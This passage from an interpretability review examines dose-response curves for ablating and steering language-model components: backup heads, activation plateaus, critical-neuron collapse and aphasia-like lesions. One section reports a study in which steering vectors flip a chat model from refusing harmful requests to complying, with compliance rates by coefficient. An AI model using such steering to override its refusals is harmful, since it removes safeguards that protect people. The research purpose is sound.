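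A straight line would not rule out a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such backups are possible by giving a small example. The main component supplies a signal *q*, which is 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is removed, and the backup supplies 1 − *q*. Ablating the backup in the intact model changes nothing, so it is perfectly dormant. But its response to *q* is a straight line, and at *q* = 0.5 it supplies half of the signal. In this example, the dormant-backup and counterweight accounts describe the same behaviour. With *q* as the dose, the counterweight has an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1, which cancel in the intact model.

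"Opposition" also poorly describes some real backups. As a group, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small were already helping before anyone removed the name-movers. Their negative gain means only that they would help more if the name-movers' signal were weaker. The word "counterweight" covers both these heads and heads that work against the answer.

The two papers make compatible claims about whether researchers can find backups without ablating anything, though they seem to disagree. The example with *q* shows that a backup and an irrelevant unit can look identical if one examines each unit by itself in the intact model. The alignment measure uses the connection between two units, which the proof does not cover.

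Disagreement remains over units that respond only once the core's signal is mostly gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their work does not exclude it. Head 10.6 is a candidate. Gong and colleagues present it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed, yet the swap experiment showed no reliable gain for it. This is not strong evidence, because the first experiment removed three name-movers and measured what the head writes directly to the logits, while the second swapped two and measured the head's total effect.

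Both kinds of compensation may occur in the same model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and divided the repair by source. With ten heads ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of that 0.97 by suppressing it less, which is a release of standing opposition. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and most of the rest came from normalisation. With 20 or more heads ablated, other heads and layers contributed at least twice as much as the release. Their contribution was calculated as a remainder, though, so it would include that of any component that suppresses the answer but was missing from the list of suppressing heads.

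The balance also changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the margin. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, reduced suppression alone offset about 73% of the loss, and the margin ended slightly above its intact value. In the largest, with 12 billion, reduced suppression offset little more than 10%, and the margin fell by about three-quarters of the removed heads' contribution. The small model had much more suppression to reduce, since its suppressing heads were taking away about 25% of the intact margin, compared with 5% in the large one.

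## Moving between two prompts: plateaus, a sharp jump, and what averaging hides

The nearly straight lines for the backup heads and the true-or-false neurons are averages, so they could hide abrupt switches on individual prompts. Language models do respond abruptly in some experiments. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel gradually moved an early activation in GPT-2 from its value on one prompt toward its value on another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed quickly. The flat stretches are now called activation plateaus.

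### Flat, jump, flat

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the experiment to newer models. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at each prompt's last token. Call the two vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, but put

A + α(B − A)

in the place of A, at 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. This is the interpolation scale from the background section, applied to the whole residual stream at one token, with another prompt's activation as the replacement. At each α they measured how far the model's final-layer activation had moved from its value in the unaltered run, and divided this by the distance at α = 1.

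In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, three pairs of dissimilar prompts gave curves that were flat near both ends, with a sharp jump in between. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". Three pairs of similar prompts, such as a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer that training divides the space of activations into stable regions. The output hardly changes when an activation moves within a region, but changes a lot when it crosses a boundary. On this reading, the two prompts in a similar pair share a region, and those in a dissimilar pair do not.

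Dividing by the final distance hides the size of the change, just as using the fully ablated score as a floor does. A straight line could represent a tiny drift within one region, as Janiak and colleagues suppose, or a large, steady change in the output. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs is smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make different, more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

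They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English-language books and ran them through five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also steepened during training, and kept steepening for longer in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. In models with random, untrained weights, the curves were close to straight. Models therefore learn the plateaus, which don't arise automatically from stacking layers.

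At the far end of the curve in this larger test, only the last token's activation comes from the second prompt. The later layers still use the first prompt's other nine tokens, so this endpoint is not equivalent to running the intact model on the second prompt. The short examples avoid this problem because their prompts differ only in the last word.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they do not explain the exception.

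### Later work on the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the activations at every layer after the interpolation and found that the plateaus flatten and the jump steepens a little with each layer. Holding the attention layers' outputs constant throughout the interpolation changed the curve only slightly, while holding the MLP layers' outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original, so normalisation is not essential.

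The shape also depends on whether both ends of the path are real activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations along a circle through two points, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output changed. Between two activations from natural text, they found a stretch of rapid change that they call a velocity barrier. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height separated the two kinds of pair well in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, with a ROC-AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

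Because zeros and averages can be off-distribution, an ablation sweep that begins on a plateau may not end on one.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They used a different method, rotating an early activation toward a direction that represents a concept, such as gender or wealth, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier exception. They summarise each curve by its "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation at which the effect passes half of the maximum effect for the weaker of the two directions being compared. In pharmacological terms, this angle is therefore closer to an EC50 than to a threshold.

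They also rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions. The combinations that just reach the set level follow the curve

(*x*/*X*)^*p* + (*y*/*Y*)^*p* = 1,

where *x* and *y* are the amounts of each direction in the mixture, and *X* and *Y* are the amounts needed when each acts alone. With *p* = 1 this is the formula for Loewe additivity. With *p* = 2 only the overall size of the change matters, scaled for each direction's potency, and random directions had a median *p* of 2.02. Concept directions had a median of 2.30, so a mixture of two concepts is slightly less effective than either concept alone. The difference is modest. For two equally potent directions, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect.

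### What "sharp" can mean

A jump on a plot with 50 points may be a true discontinuity, where the output changes by a fixed amount however small the change in dose, or a steep slope that falls between two points. Any jump in the curves above must be a steep slope, because matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation and the usual activation functions are all continuous, and a fixed sequence of continuous operations is also continuous.

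The slope can still be very steep, because each layer can stretch what the previous layer has already stretched. If every layer widened the gap between two activations on either side of a boundary by only 10%, 35 layers would widen it about 28-fold. The gradual sharpening in GPT-2 Large is consistent with this compounding. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer's MLP changed sign during an interpolation that crossed only one visible boundary, so the jump does not come from one unit switching on.

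True discontinuities occur when a model makes a discrete choice, most commonly of the next token. If a model always picks the token with the highest logit, margins of +0.01 and −0.01 give different tokens, even though the probabilities are nearly identical. The chosen token then becomes part of the input, so the rest of the text can diverge completely.

Mixture-of-experts models make another discrete choice inside the network. Instead of one MLP per layer, they have many, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the activation can replace one with the other, and the layer's output jumps. The five models in the 1,000-pair test have no experts, and Janiak and colleagues measured the output before a token was chosen, so neither discontinuity could have caused the jumps they found.

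### Jumps that come from the score

A score with a cut-off can jump even when the change inside the model is smooth. Suppose ablation lowers the average margin linearly from 3.0 to −1.0, and the margins of individual prompts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.3. Accuracy is then the share of prompts with a margin above zero.

| Ablation strength | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
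| 0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 25% |
| 1 | −1.0 | under 0.1% |

Every increase in ablation strength did the same amount of harm, but a plot of accuracy would show a plateau, a sharp drop near 0.75 and a second plateau. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model tolerates damage up to a critical point.

The same issue is central to a debate about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models performed at about chance and larger ones did much better, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent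 and each is right 60% of the time, the model scores 0.6%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden gain when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used scores that give partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

This doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks performance stays near chance until a model's training loss falls below a certain value, and that the pattern remains when scores are continuous. A score with a cut-off may also be the right one for a practical question, since a sum with one wrong digit is of little use, but such a score can't show whether the underlying change was abrupt.

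In an ablation experiment, an exact-match score exaggerates damage at low doses, whereas the margin-based accuracy in the table hides it. If damage lowers per-token accuracy from 100% to 95%, the share of fully correct ten-token answers falls by 40 percentage points.

Even a continuous score can turn a straight line into a curve. With only two candidate tokens, margins of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 correspond to probabilities of 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2% for the right one, so equal steps in the margin produce an S-shaped curve in probability. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had the opposite problem in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Plots of KL divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change, tended to obscure the plateaus, so they measured the distance between final-layer activations instead.

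The jumps between prompts are harder to attribute to the score, because distance between activations has no cut-off. For the dissimilar pairs, the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions also changed in much the same way as that distance.

### Smooth averages made of steps

Averaging can cause the reverse error. Suppose that each prompt's answer flips abruptly at its own ablation strength, and that these flip doses follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, centred on 0.5 with a scale of 0.1. The share of prompts that have flipped at strength *a* is

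1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − 0.5)/0.1)).

At strengths of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 27%, 50% and 73%. The average is a smooth curve, although no prompt has a smooth response. The average would be identical at every strength if each prompt changed gradually along this curve. At 0.4, every prompt would then have changed by 27%, whereas here 27% of the prompts have changed completely and the other 73% are untouched.

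Something like this happens with activation plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed 1,000 activations in GPT-2 Small toward other real activations in steps of 0.5 units and recorded where each curve was steepest. The steepest point was at step 41 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 steps. If these positions followed a normal distribution, the average curve would take about 27 steps to rise from 10% to 90% of its full height, even if every jump were instantaneous.

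Janiak and colleagues point out the same problem in their own data. Their median curves could become steeper during training only because the jumps of different pairs move closer together. So they also measured the steepest slope of each pair's curve and took the median of those slopes. Differences in where the jumps occur don't affect this median, because each slope is measured before the curves are combined. It also rose with model size and training, which is better evidence that the individual jumps sharpen.

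Pharmacologists and toxicologists have dealt with this for about a century, because many of their tests have a quantal outcome. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced the median lethal dose, or LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals in a test. Each animal either dies or survives, but the percentage killed rises smoothly with dose because some animals tolerate more than others. In 1934 the American biologist Chester Bliss, after whom Bliss independence is named, published the probit method, which turns such curves into straight lines. It assumes that the logarithm of the tolerated dose follows a normal distribution, and converts each percentage killed into the matching number of standard deviations from the mean.

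The slope of a probit line is one divided by the standard deviation of the log tolerances. A steep line therefore means that the animals have similar tolerances, but it does not show how suddenly any one of them responded. Likewise, when each prompt flips once, the steepness of a plot of accuracy against ablation strength measures how similar the prompts' thresholds are, not how suddenly each one flips.

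Trevan and Bliss had to infer the spread of tolerances from group results because an animal killed by one dose can't be given another. Researchers studying a network can run the same prompt at every dose and measure its threshold directly.

### The frog-egg experiment

The best-known demonstration that step-like individual responses can average into a smooth curve comes from cell biology. In 1998 James Ferrell and Eric Machleder treated immature frog eggs with progesterone, the hormone that makes them mature, and measured how much of the enzyme MAPK had gained the phosphate groups that activate it. In pooled samples of 11 to 39 eggs, the response to progesterone was gradual, with a Hill coefficient of about 1. Swain Lab's *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory* includes pages from their paper.

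They then examined 190 treated eggs one at a time. In every egg, either more than 90% or less than 10% of the maximum amount of MAPK was active. If each egg's curve had a Hill coefficient of 5, about a fifth of the eggs at the half-effective dose should have been between those limits. Ferrell and Machleder calculated from the absence of intermediate eggs that the Hill coefficient for a single egg was at least 42. With a coefficient of 42, an 11% increase in dose takes the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum, compared with the 81-fold increase needed with a coefficient of 1.

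The eggs do this through positive feedback. A protein called Mos activates MAPK, and active MAPK causes the egg to make more Mos. According to Stanford University's *Cell Fate, Biochemical Switches, and Xenopus Oocyte Maturation*, an egg contains about 180 billion MAPK molecules, so it could in principle settle at almost any level of activity, but the feedback leaves only two stable levels, one low and one high. When progesterone rises far enough, the low level disappears and the egg moves to the high one. It stays there for many hours after the hormone is washed away. When researchers blocked the feedback, the response to Mos was no longer all-or-none.

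A single pass through a transformer has no such loop. The activations go through a fixed number of layers once, so the output depends only on the current value of α, and lowering α again restores the earlier output. The stable regions still resemble the eggs' two states in that intermediate outputs are rare. Text generation is a closer match to the eggs because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early change can perpetuate itself.

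### How widely flip doses vary

Few interpretability papers report thresholds for individual prompts. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant data in *Genesis Steering*, using steering vectors that make a chat model more or less likely to refuse a request. They tested every whole-number steering coefficient up to a maximum and recorded the lowest one that flipped each prompt's response from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, without making it incoherent.

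On one set of 100 harmful requests, the model Tülu-3-8B complied with 1% when unsteered. With one of the steering vectors, it complied with 7% at a coefficient of 2, 32% at 4 and 74% at 6. A logistic curve centred on 4.8 with a scale of 1.1 comes within about one percentage point of all four results. The fit is this close partly by luck, since a share of 32% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If prompts that flip to compliance stay flipped over this range, the middle half of the flip doses lies between about 3.6 and 6.0. That spread is slightly wider, relative to its centre, than in the made-up example, where the middle half lies between 0.39 and 0.61.

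Each response in this experiment receives a single label, so every prompt's curve has to be a step, and the data can't show whether the change inside the model was abrupt. But a coefficient near the middle of the range has no effect on some prompts and completely flips others.

The centre also varies between kinds of prompt. When the same vector was applied in the opposite direction, to make the model refuse harmless requests, the median flip dose was 1, 3 or 4, depending on the test set. Pooling the three sets would stretch the curve further. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the region for the target language. When they steered a model from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength.

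### Telling the cases apart

Four kinds of response on individual prompts can produce the curves described so far. The mean alone is not enough to tell them apart, but plotting each prompt separately and using smaller dose steps is.

| Response on each prompt | Mean curve | Single-prompt curves | Largest change between neighbouring doses as steps get finer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Gradual | Gradual | Shrinks in proportion |
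| Steep, at about the same dose | Steep | Steep, close together | Shrinks once steps are narrower than the slope |
| Steep, at scattered doses | Gradual | Steep, far apart | Shrinks once steps are narrower than the slope |
| Discontinuous | Steep or gradual, depending on scatter | Steps | Stays the same size |

If a single prompt's output follows a logistic curve with a scale of 0.005, and doses are 0.02 apart, roughly the spacing in a 50-point sweep, as much as 76% of the total change can fall between two neighbouring points, which looks like a step. With doses 0.002 apart, the largest change between neighbours is 10%, and with doses 0.0002 apart it is 1%. If the model had switched experts instead, the jump would remain at every spacing. This test takes little compute because the extra doses are needed only around the jump. It can stop working at very fine spacings, because models often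 store numbers with 16 bits and rounding eventually turns any slope into tiny steps. It also can't be used when the dose is a count of removed neurons, as in the sudden collapses covered in the next section.

Changing the score is a separate check. If accuracy drops sharply while the margin on the same prompts declines steadily, the cut-off used to score accuracy produced the drop. If the margin and the distance between activations both jump at the same dose, the change is probably abrupt inside the model. Using two continuous scores is safer than using one, because the same plateaus look different when measured by distance and by KL divergence.

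Papers should report the spread of thresholds beside the mean, for example as a median flip dose with the range covering the middle half of the prompts. The share of prompts that flipped at all is just as necessary. In Bodin and colleagues' data, two steering vectors had the same median flip dose of 5 on one set of harmful requests. But across that set and a second one, one vector flipped 99% of the prompts the model had initially refused, and the other flipped only 46%. The median leaves out prompts that never flip, so it measures potency but not efficacy.

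For gradual responses, the equivalent of a flip dose is the dose at which each prompt reaches half its own maximum effect, together with the steepness of its curve at that point. None of this requires more model runs than the mean curve does, because a researcher must compute every prompt's result before averaging. The sweeps of the name-movers and the true-or-false neurons must already have produced per-prompt curves, and plotting a few dozen of them would show whether the straight mean lines are averages of steps.

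## Removing more and more units: sudden collapse or gradual decline

Most experiments in this section use the number or share of units or weights removed as the dose. In some, performance collapses suddenly after experimenters remove a handful of neurons. In others, it declines gradually as they remove much larger parts of the model.

This kind of dose, the amount removed, comes from brain research. In a 1929 book, the psychologist Karl Lashley described removing pieces of cortex from rats and then testing them in mazes. Their errors increased with the amount of cortex removed and depended little on which part it was, a pattern he called mass action. Critics replied that a rat uses several senses to find its way, so a larger lesion may simply take away more of its cues.

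In the 1980s, researchers who built small neural networks described a similar property, graceful degradation. When each memory is stored across many units, losing a few units slightly blurs all the memories without erasing any. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used such damage to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. They trained a network to turn written words into meanings, then removed or disturbed some of its connections. The damaged network made errors like those of people with the disorder, who may read "peach" as "apricot".

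### A handful of neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would cripple a large language model. They ranked each model's neurons by sensitivity, adding strong random noise to the input 100 times and measuring how much each neuron's output changed on average. They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They use "neuron" broadly, and most of the critical ones belong to the down-projection, the matrix that converts an MLP layer's activations into the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

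All 21 models tested, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, reached the tenfold mark with 45 or fewer neurons removed, and six needed only three. For a given model, the method picked out the same neurons with any input text of at least about ten tokens.

In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma. The masked model therefore gave the correct tokens far less probability than random guessing would. Perplexity can go this high because it has no upper limit and keeps rising as a model becomes more confident in wrong tokens.

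Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after masking. Random guessing would score about 10% on one of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Two of the models responded to simple questions with strings of backslashes. They could no longer give any answer, so a zero score does not show whether they still had the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

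The last step of the collapse is much larger than the earlier ones. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which behave like the margins in earlier sections, are 1.0, −0.2 and −12.2. Masking the second neuron lowers the log-odds by 1.2 and masking the third lowers them by 12.0, so the jump is not an artifact of the probability scale.

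The collapse also happens only when the whole set is removed. Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small models. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Critical neurons masked | Perplexity, averaged over combinations | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 1,585,571 | 14.28 |

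Removing any three of the four neurons does modest harm, so the collapse does not come from one neuron that happens to be last in the list. On the logarithmic scale, removing all four has about 126 times the summed effect of removing each one alone. For the name-movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small, the corresponding factor was 1.9.

### Is it a phase transition?

Qin and colleagues call the collapse a phase transition, the term for changes such as melting and boiling. In physics, the term implies that a large change occurs at a critical value and becomes sharper as the system grows.

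A removal curve is weak evidence for this. With three critical neurons, it has only four points, for zero, one, two or three removed. Like any removal curve, it also omits the effect of partly ablating a neuron, and its shape depends on the order of removal.

A better test keeps the set of neurons fixed and scales their outputs. Qin and colleagues did this in an appendix to check that complete masking was the most destructive choice. They multiplied the outputs of all the critical neurons by a factor β, which corresponds to an ablation strength of *a* = 1 − β on the interpolation scale.

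| Factor β | Ablation strength *a* | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 1 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 2 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 6 | 189 | 401 |

Ablation at half strength does little damage to either model, but both fail badly at 0.7. In the DeepSeek model, 3% of the total rise in log-perplexity has occurred by half strength and 92% by 0.7. The curve has a clear threshold and is much steeper than those for the name-movers or the true-or-false neurons. It is still a slope rather than a true discontinuity, for the reasons given in the previous section, and doses between 0.5 and 0.7 would show how steep it is.

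The Llama curve is harder to interpret because its figures appear to be averages of perplexity over 1,000 text samples, and a few extreme values can dominate such an average. If 999 texts had a perplexity of 6 and one had a perplexity of 3.85 million, the average would be about 3,900, which is more than the 2,194 measured at *a* = 0.7. The threshold could therefore differ between texts, with most of them still unaffected at that dose. The median, or the share of texts on which the model has collapsed, would show whether this is the case.

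The damage shrinks again when ablation goes past full removal. At *a* = 2, each critical neuron's output has its normal size but the opposite sign, and Llama's perplexity is 26, compared with 3.9 million when the same neurons are silenced. This suggests that the outputs matter mainly because they are large, since we would expect reversing them to do more harm than silencing them if they carried a signal about the particular text.

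Those outputs may also be nearly constant, which would fit with the same neurons being critical for every text. If so, zeroing them removes little information, and most of the damage would be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Mean ablation would test this, because it would restore the constant value.

Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons are not "merely scale outliers", since the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. This rules out rounding errors but not scale outliers, because a very large value is equally large in every format. Their ranking also favours neurons with large outputs, because it uses the absolute size of the change. However, activation size alone is not enough to identify the critical neurons. Ranking by it did not find the critical sets in three models of about 70 billion parameters, where masking even 1,000 neurons raised perplexity only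 modestly.

The closest precedent is Mengxia Yu and colleagues' work on super weights in late 2024. They found that zeroing a single weight out of billions could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to chance. Super weights are also in the down-projection, and they produce unusually large activations that persist through later layers. Yu and colleagues also varied these weights continuously from zero to three times their normal value, and some values above normal improved accuracy slightly.

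### What the length of the list measures

The number of neurons removed before a collapse depends on the ranking as well as on the model. The search tests only the top-ranked neuron, the top two, and so on. If a collapse requires removing the neurons ranked 2nd, 9th and 45th, the result is 45, even though removing those three would have been enough. The results of 45 for Qwen2.5-32B and three for Qwen2.5-72B therefore don't show that the smaller model is 15 times as robust.

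The collapses also differ in severity. When Qin and colleagues raised the criterion for collapse from a tenfold to a hundredfold rise in perplexity, removing three neurons was still enough for Gemma-7B and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but removing 1,000 was not enough for Qwen2.5-32B. Its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101 at the 45th neuron, which is serious damage but far less severe than Gemma's. Qwen2.5-32B is an exception to the paper's claim that every model collapses at a sharp threshold.

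Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found an even wider range in the number of neurons needed to cause collapse in two 7-billion-parameter models that describe images. They masked neurons in the gate projection, an MLP matrix that controls how strongly each neuron responds. Masking five neurons was enough to collapse LLaVA-1.5 for all ten object categories, and the model then produced only end-of-text tokens. Collapsing InstructBLIP took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the category.

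Both models are built on versions of the same language model, Vicuna-7B, so the contrast is surprising. But Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by a gradient, a measure of how much a small change in the neuron would affect the model's error. The different rankings may explain some of the contrast. Comparing the models' fragility would require applying both rankings to both models.

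Lu and colleagues describe a two-stage collapse in which the model first produces malformed text and then suddenly fails completely. The second stage is sudden partly because of how they define a complete collapse: perplexity must rise tenfold from one masking step to the next, and the CLIP score, which measures how well the description matches the image, must be low. If perplexity doubled at each of ten steps, it would end up about 1,000 times higher without ever meeting this definition. Each step in InstructBLIP also masked another 100 neurons, so a rise that looks sudden could have been spread over any number of them.

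Masking more neurons from a ranked list can even do less damage. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qin and colleagues masked the most sensitive neurons in the MLP matrices other than the down-projection. Perplexity rose from 18.2 to 40.3 with ten neurons masked, but was 40.1 with 100, a tiny reversal. Larger reversals can occur when some parts of a model work against its answer, as the negative name-movers do.

Components that work against the predicted token are common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided the predicted token's logit into contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Suppose five components contribute +2.5, −2.0, +2.0, +1.5 and −1.0 to a margin of 3.0, and a researcher removes them in order of absolute size.

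| Components removed | Last one removed | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | +2.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0 |

The model does much better with two components removed than with one. A search that stopped at the first margin below 1.0 would report that one component is critical and miss the recovery. Ranking components by signed contribution avoids this problem when their contributions simply add up. In a real network, though, each removal changes what later components compute, so the curve may still go up and down.

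Oskin used signed contributions to choose 13 components in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Removing them changed a prediction, while removing 13 random components did not. Keeping only eight components at the position of the prediction, and setting all the others there to zero, was enough to produce the same token. The number of components whose removal changes a prediction can therefore differ from the number sufficient to produce it.

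### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Several groups have tried to reproduce its symptoms in language models, usually by damaging far more than a handful of neurons. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed random weights in five models of about 1 billion parameters. Each lesion affected one of seven weight matrices in one layer, at a severity of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The damaged models answered 20 prompts from a text-based aphasia test, and another language model checked the answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning and repetition.

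At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. These rates combine all lesion severities, so they do not form a dose-response curve. They also include symptoms that the models show without damage. On prompts that called for connected text, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 33.4% with lesions and 32.3% without. The rate of problems with meaning was 4.3% with lesions and 4.4% without. After subtracting the undamaged rates, the average single-layer lesion had very little effect on these symptoms. Lesions more than about 70% of the way through a model had almost no effect.

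Roll and colleagues report that the profile of symptom rates typically moved by 3.7 percentage points between neighbouring severities. This figure is a distance across all 21 symptoms combined, so it measures the size of the change but not its direction, and it doesn't show that symptoms increase steadily with the dose.

Larger lesions had clearer effects. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Roll and colleagues damaged the key matrix, which helps decide which tokens an attention head attends to, in the first 13 of 26 layers at once. As a control, they zeroed the same number of weights at random. The intact model's answers averaged 27.4 words.

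| Lesion | Answer length in words, targeted / random | Answers with any symptom, targeted / random |
|---|---|---|
| Key matrix, 75% | 18.2 / 25.9 | 70% / 80% |
| Key matrix, 100% | 2.9 / 26.9 | 80% / 83% |
| Gate matrix, 75% | 22.1 / 29.1 | 100% / 88% |
| Gate matrix, 100% | 1.0 / 26.5 | 90% / 97% |

Answer length collapses between 75% and 100% severity under the targeted lesions, but not under the random ones. Symptom rates barely differ between the two, and at 100% they are slightly higher for the random lesions. This is because a fully lesioned gate matrix reduces every answer to a bit of punctuation, which leaves few symptoms to find. A curve of symptoms against severity could therefore fall just as the model stops producing language.

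In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that targeted lesions caused a gradual decline. They fine-tuned two models on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but often meaningless. They ranked the models' units by how much each contributed to this fine-tuning. They then scrambled the weights of the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of units in the original models, and scored the lesioned models on a text version of a clinical test with a maximum score of 100.

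The scores fell as the dose increased. Random lesions of the same size also lowered them, but by less, and the paper describes both as dose-response relationships. The intact models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, and the clinical cut-off for aphasia is 93.8, so losing about one point is enough for a "diagnosis". The size of the fall is therefore more informative than whether a model scores below the cut-off.

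One of the two models, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1,024 experts, so the four doses destroy roughly 5, 10, 15 and 20 of them. Each token passes through only eight of the 64 experts in a layer. Losing one expert therefore directly affects only some tokens, which may be one reason for the gradual decline.

An earlier experiment on OLMoE used much larger doses. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, ranked the experts by how much harm scrambling each one alone did, and then scrambled them cumulatively, 10% of the list at a time. A score for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings fell from 0.569 to 0.107 at the first step and then stayed at about 0.1. Accuracy on grammar fell from 75.4% to 57.4% at the first step and levelled off at about 49% once 30% of the list was scrambled.

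The paper attributes the levelling-off partly to redundancy among the remaining experts. A simpler explanation for grammar is that the model chooses between two sentences in each question, so chance is 50% and the score had no room to fall further. After the first step, the model retained 29% of its grammatical performance, measured above chance, and 19% of its score for meaning, measured above zero.

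The first step is also too large to show the shape of the decline, because it removed about 55 experts from the list for meaning and about 100 from the list for grammar. The 2026 doses, of up to 20 experts, were all smaller than this step, and the decline across them was gradual, although the ranking and the test were different.

### What decides between collapse and decline

A random lesion is unlikely to remove every neuron in a small critical set. If a model collapses only when it loses four particular neurons, removing a random 1% of its neurons will include all four about once in 100 million attempts. At 50%, the chance is 1 in 16. Targeted removal can eliminate the same set at a dose of four neurons.

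Averages over many random lesions can therefore look gradual even when single lesions do not. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random neurons in another MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-1B, the up-projection, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Perplexity is unlikely to fall much below its intact value of 17.9, so a spread this wide implies that some lesions did far more harm than others. For example, 80 lesions with no effect and 20 that raised perplexity to about 500 would give almost the same average and standard deviation.

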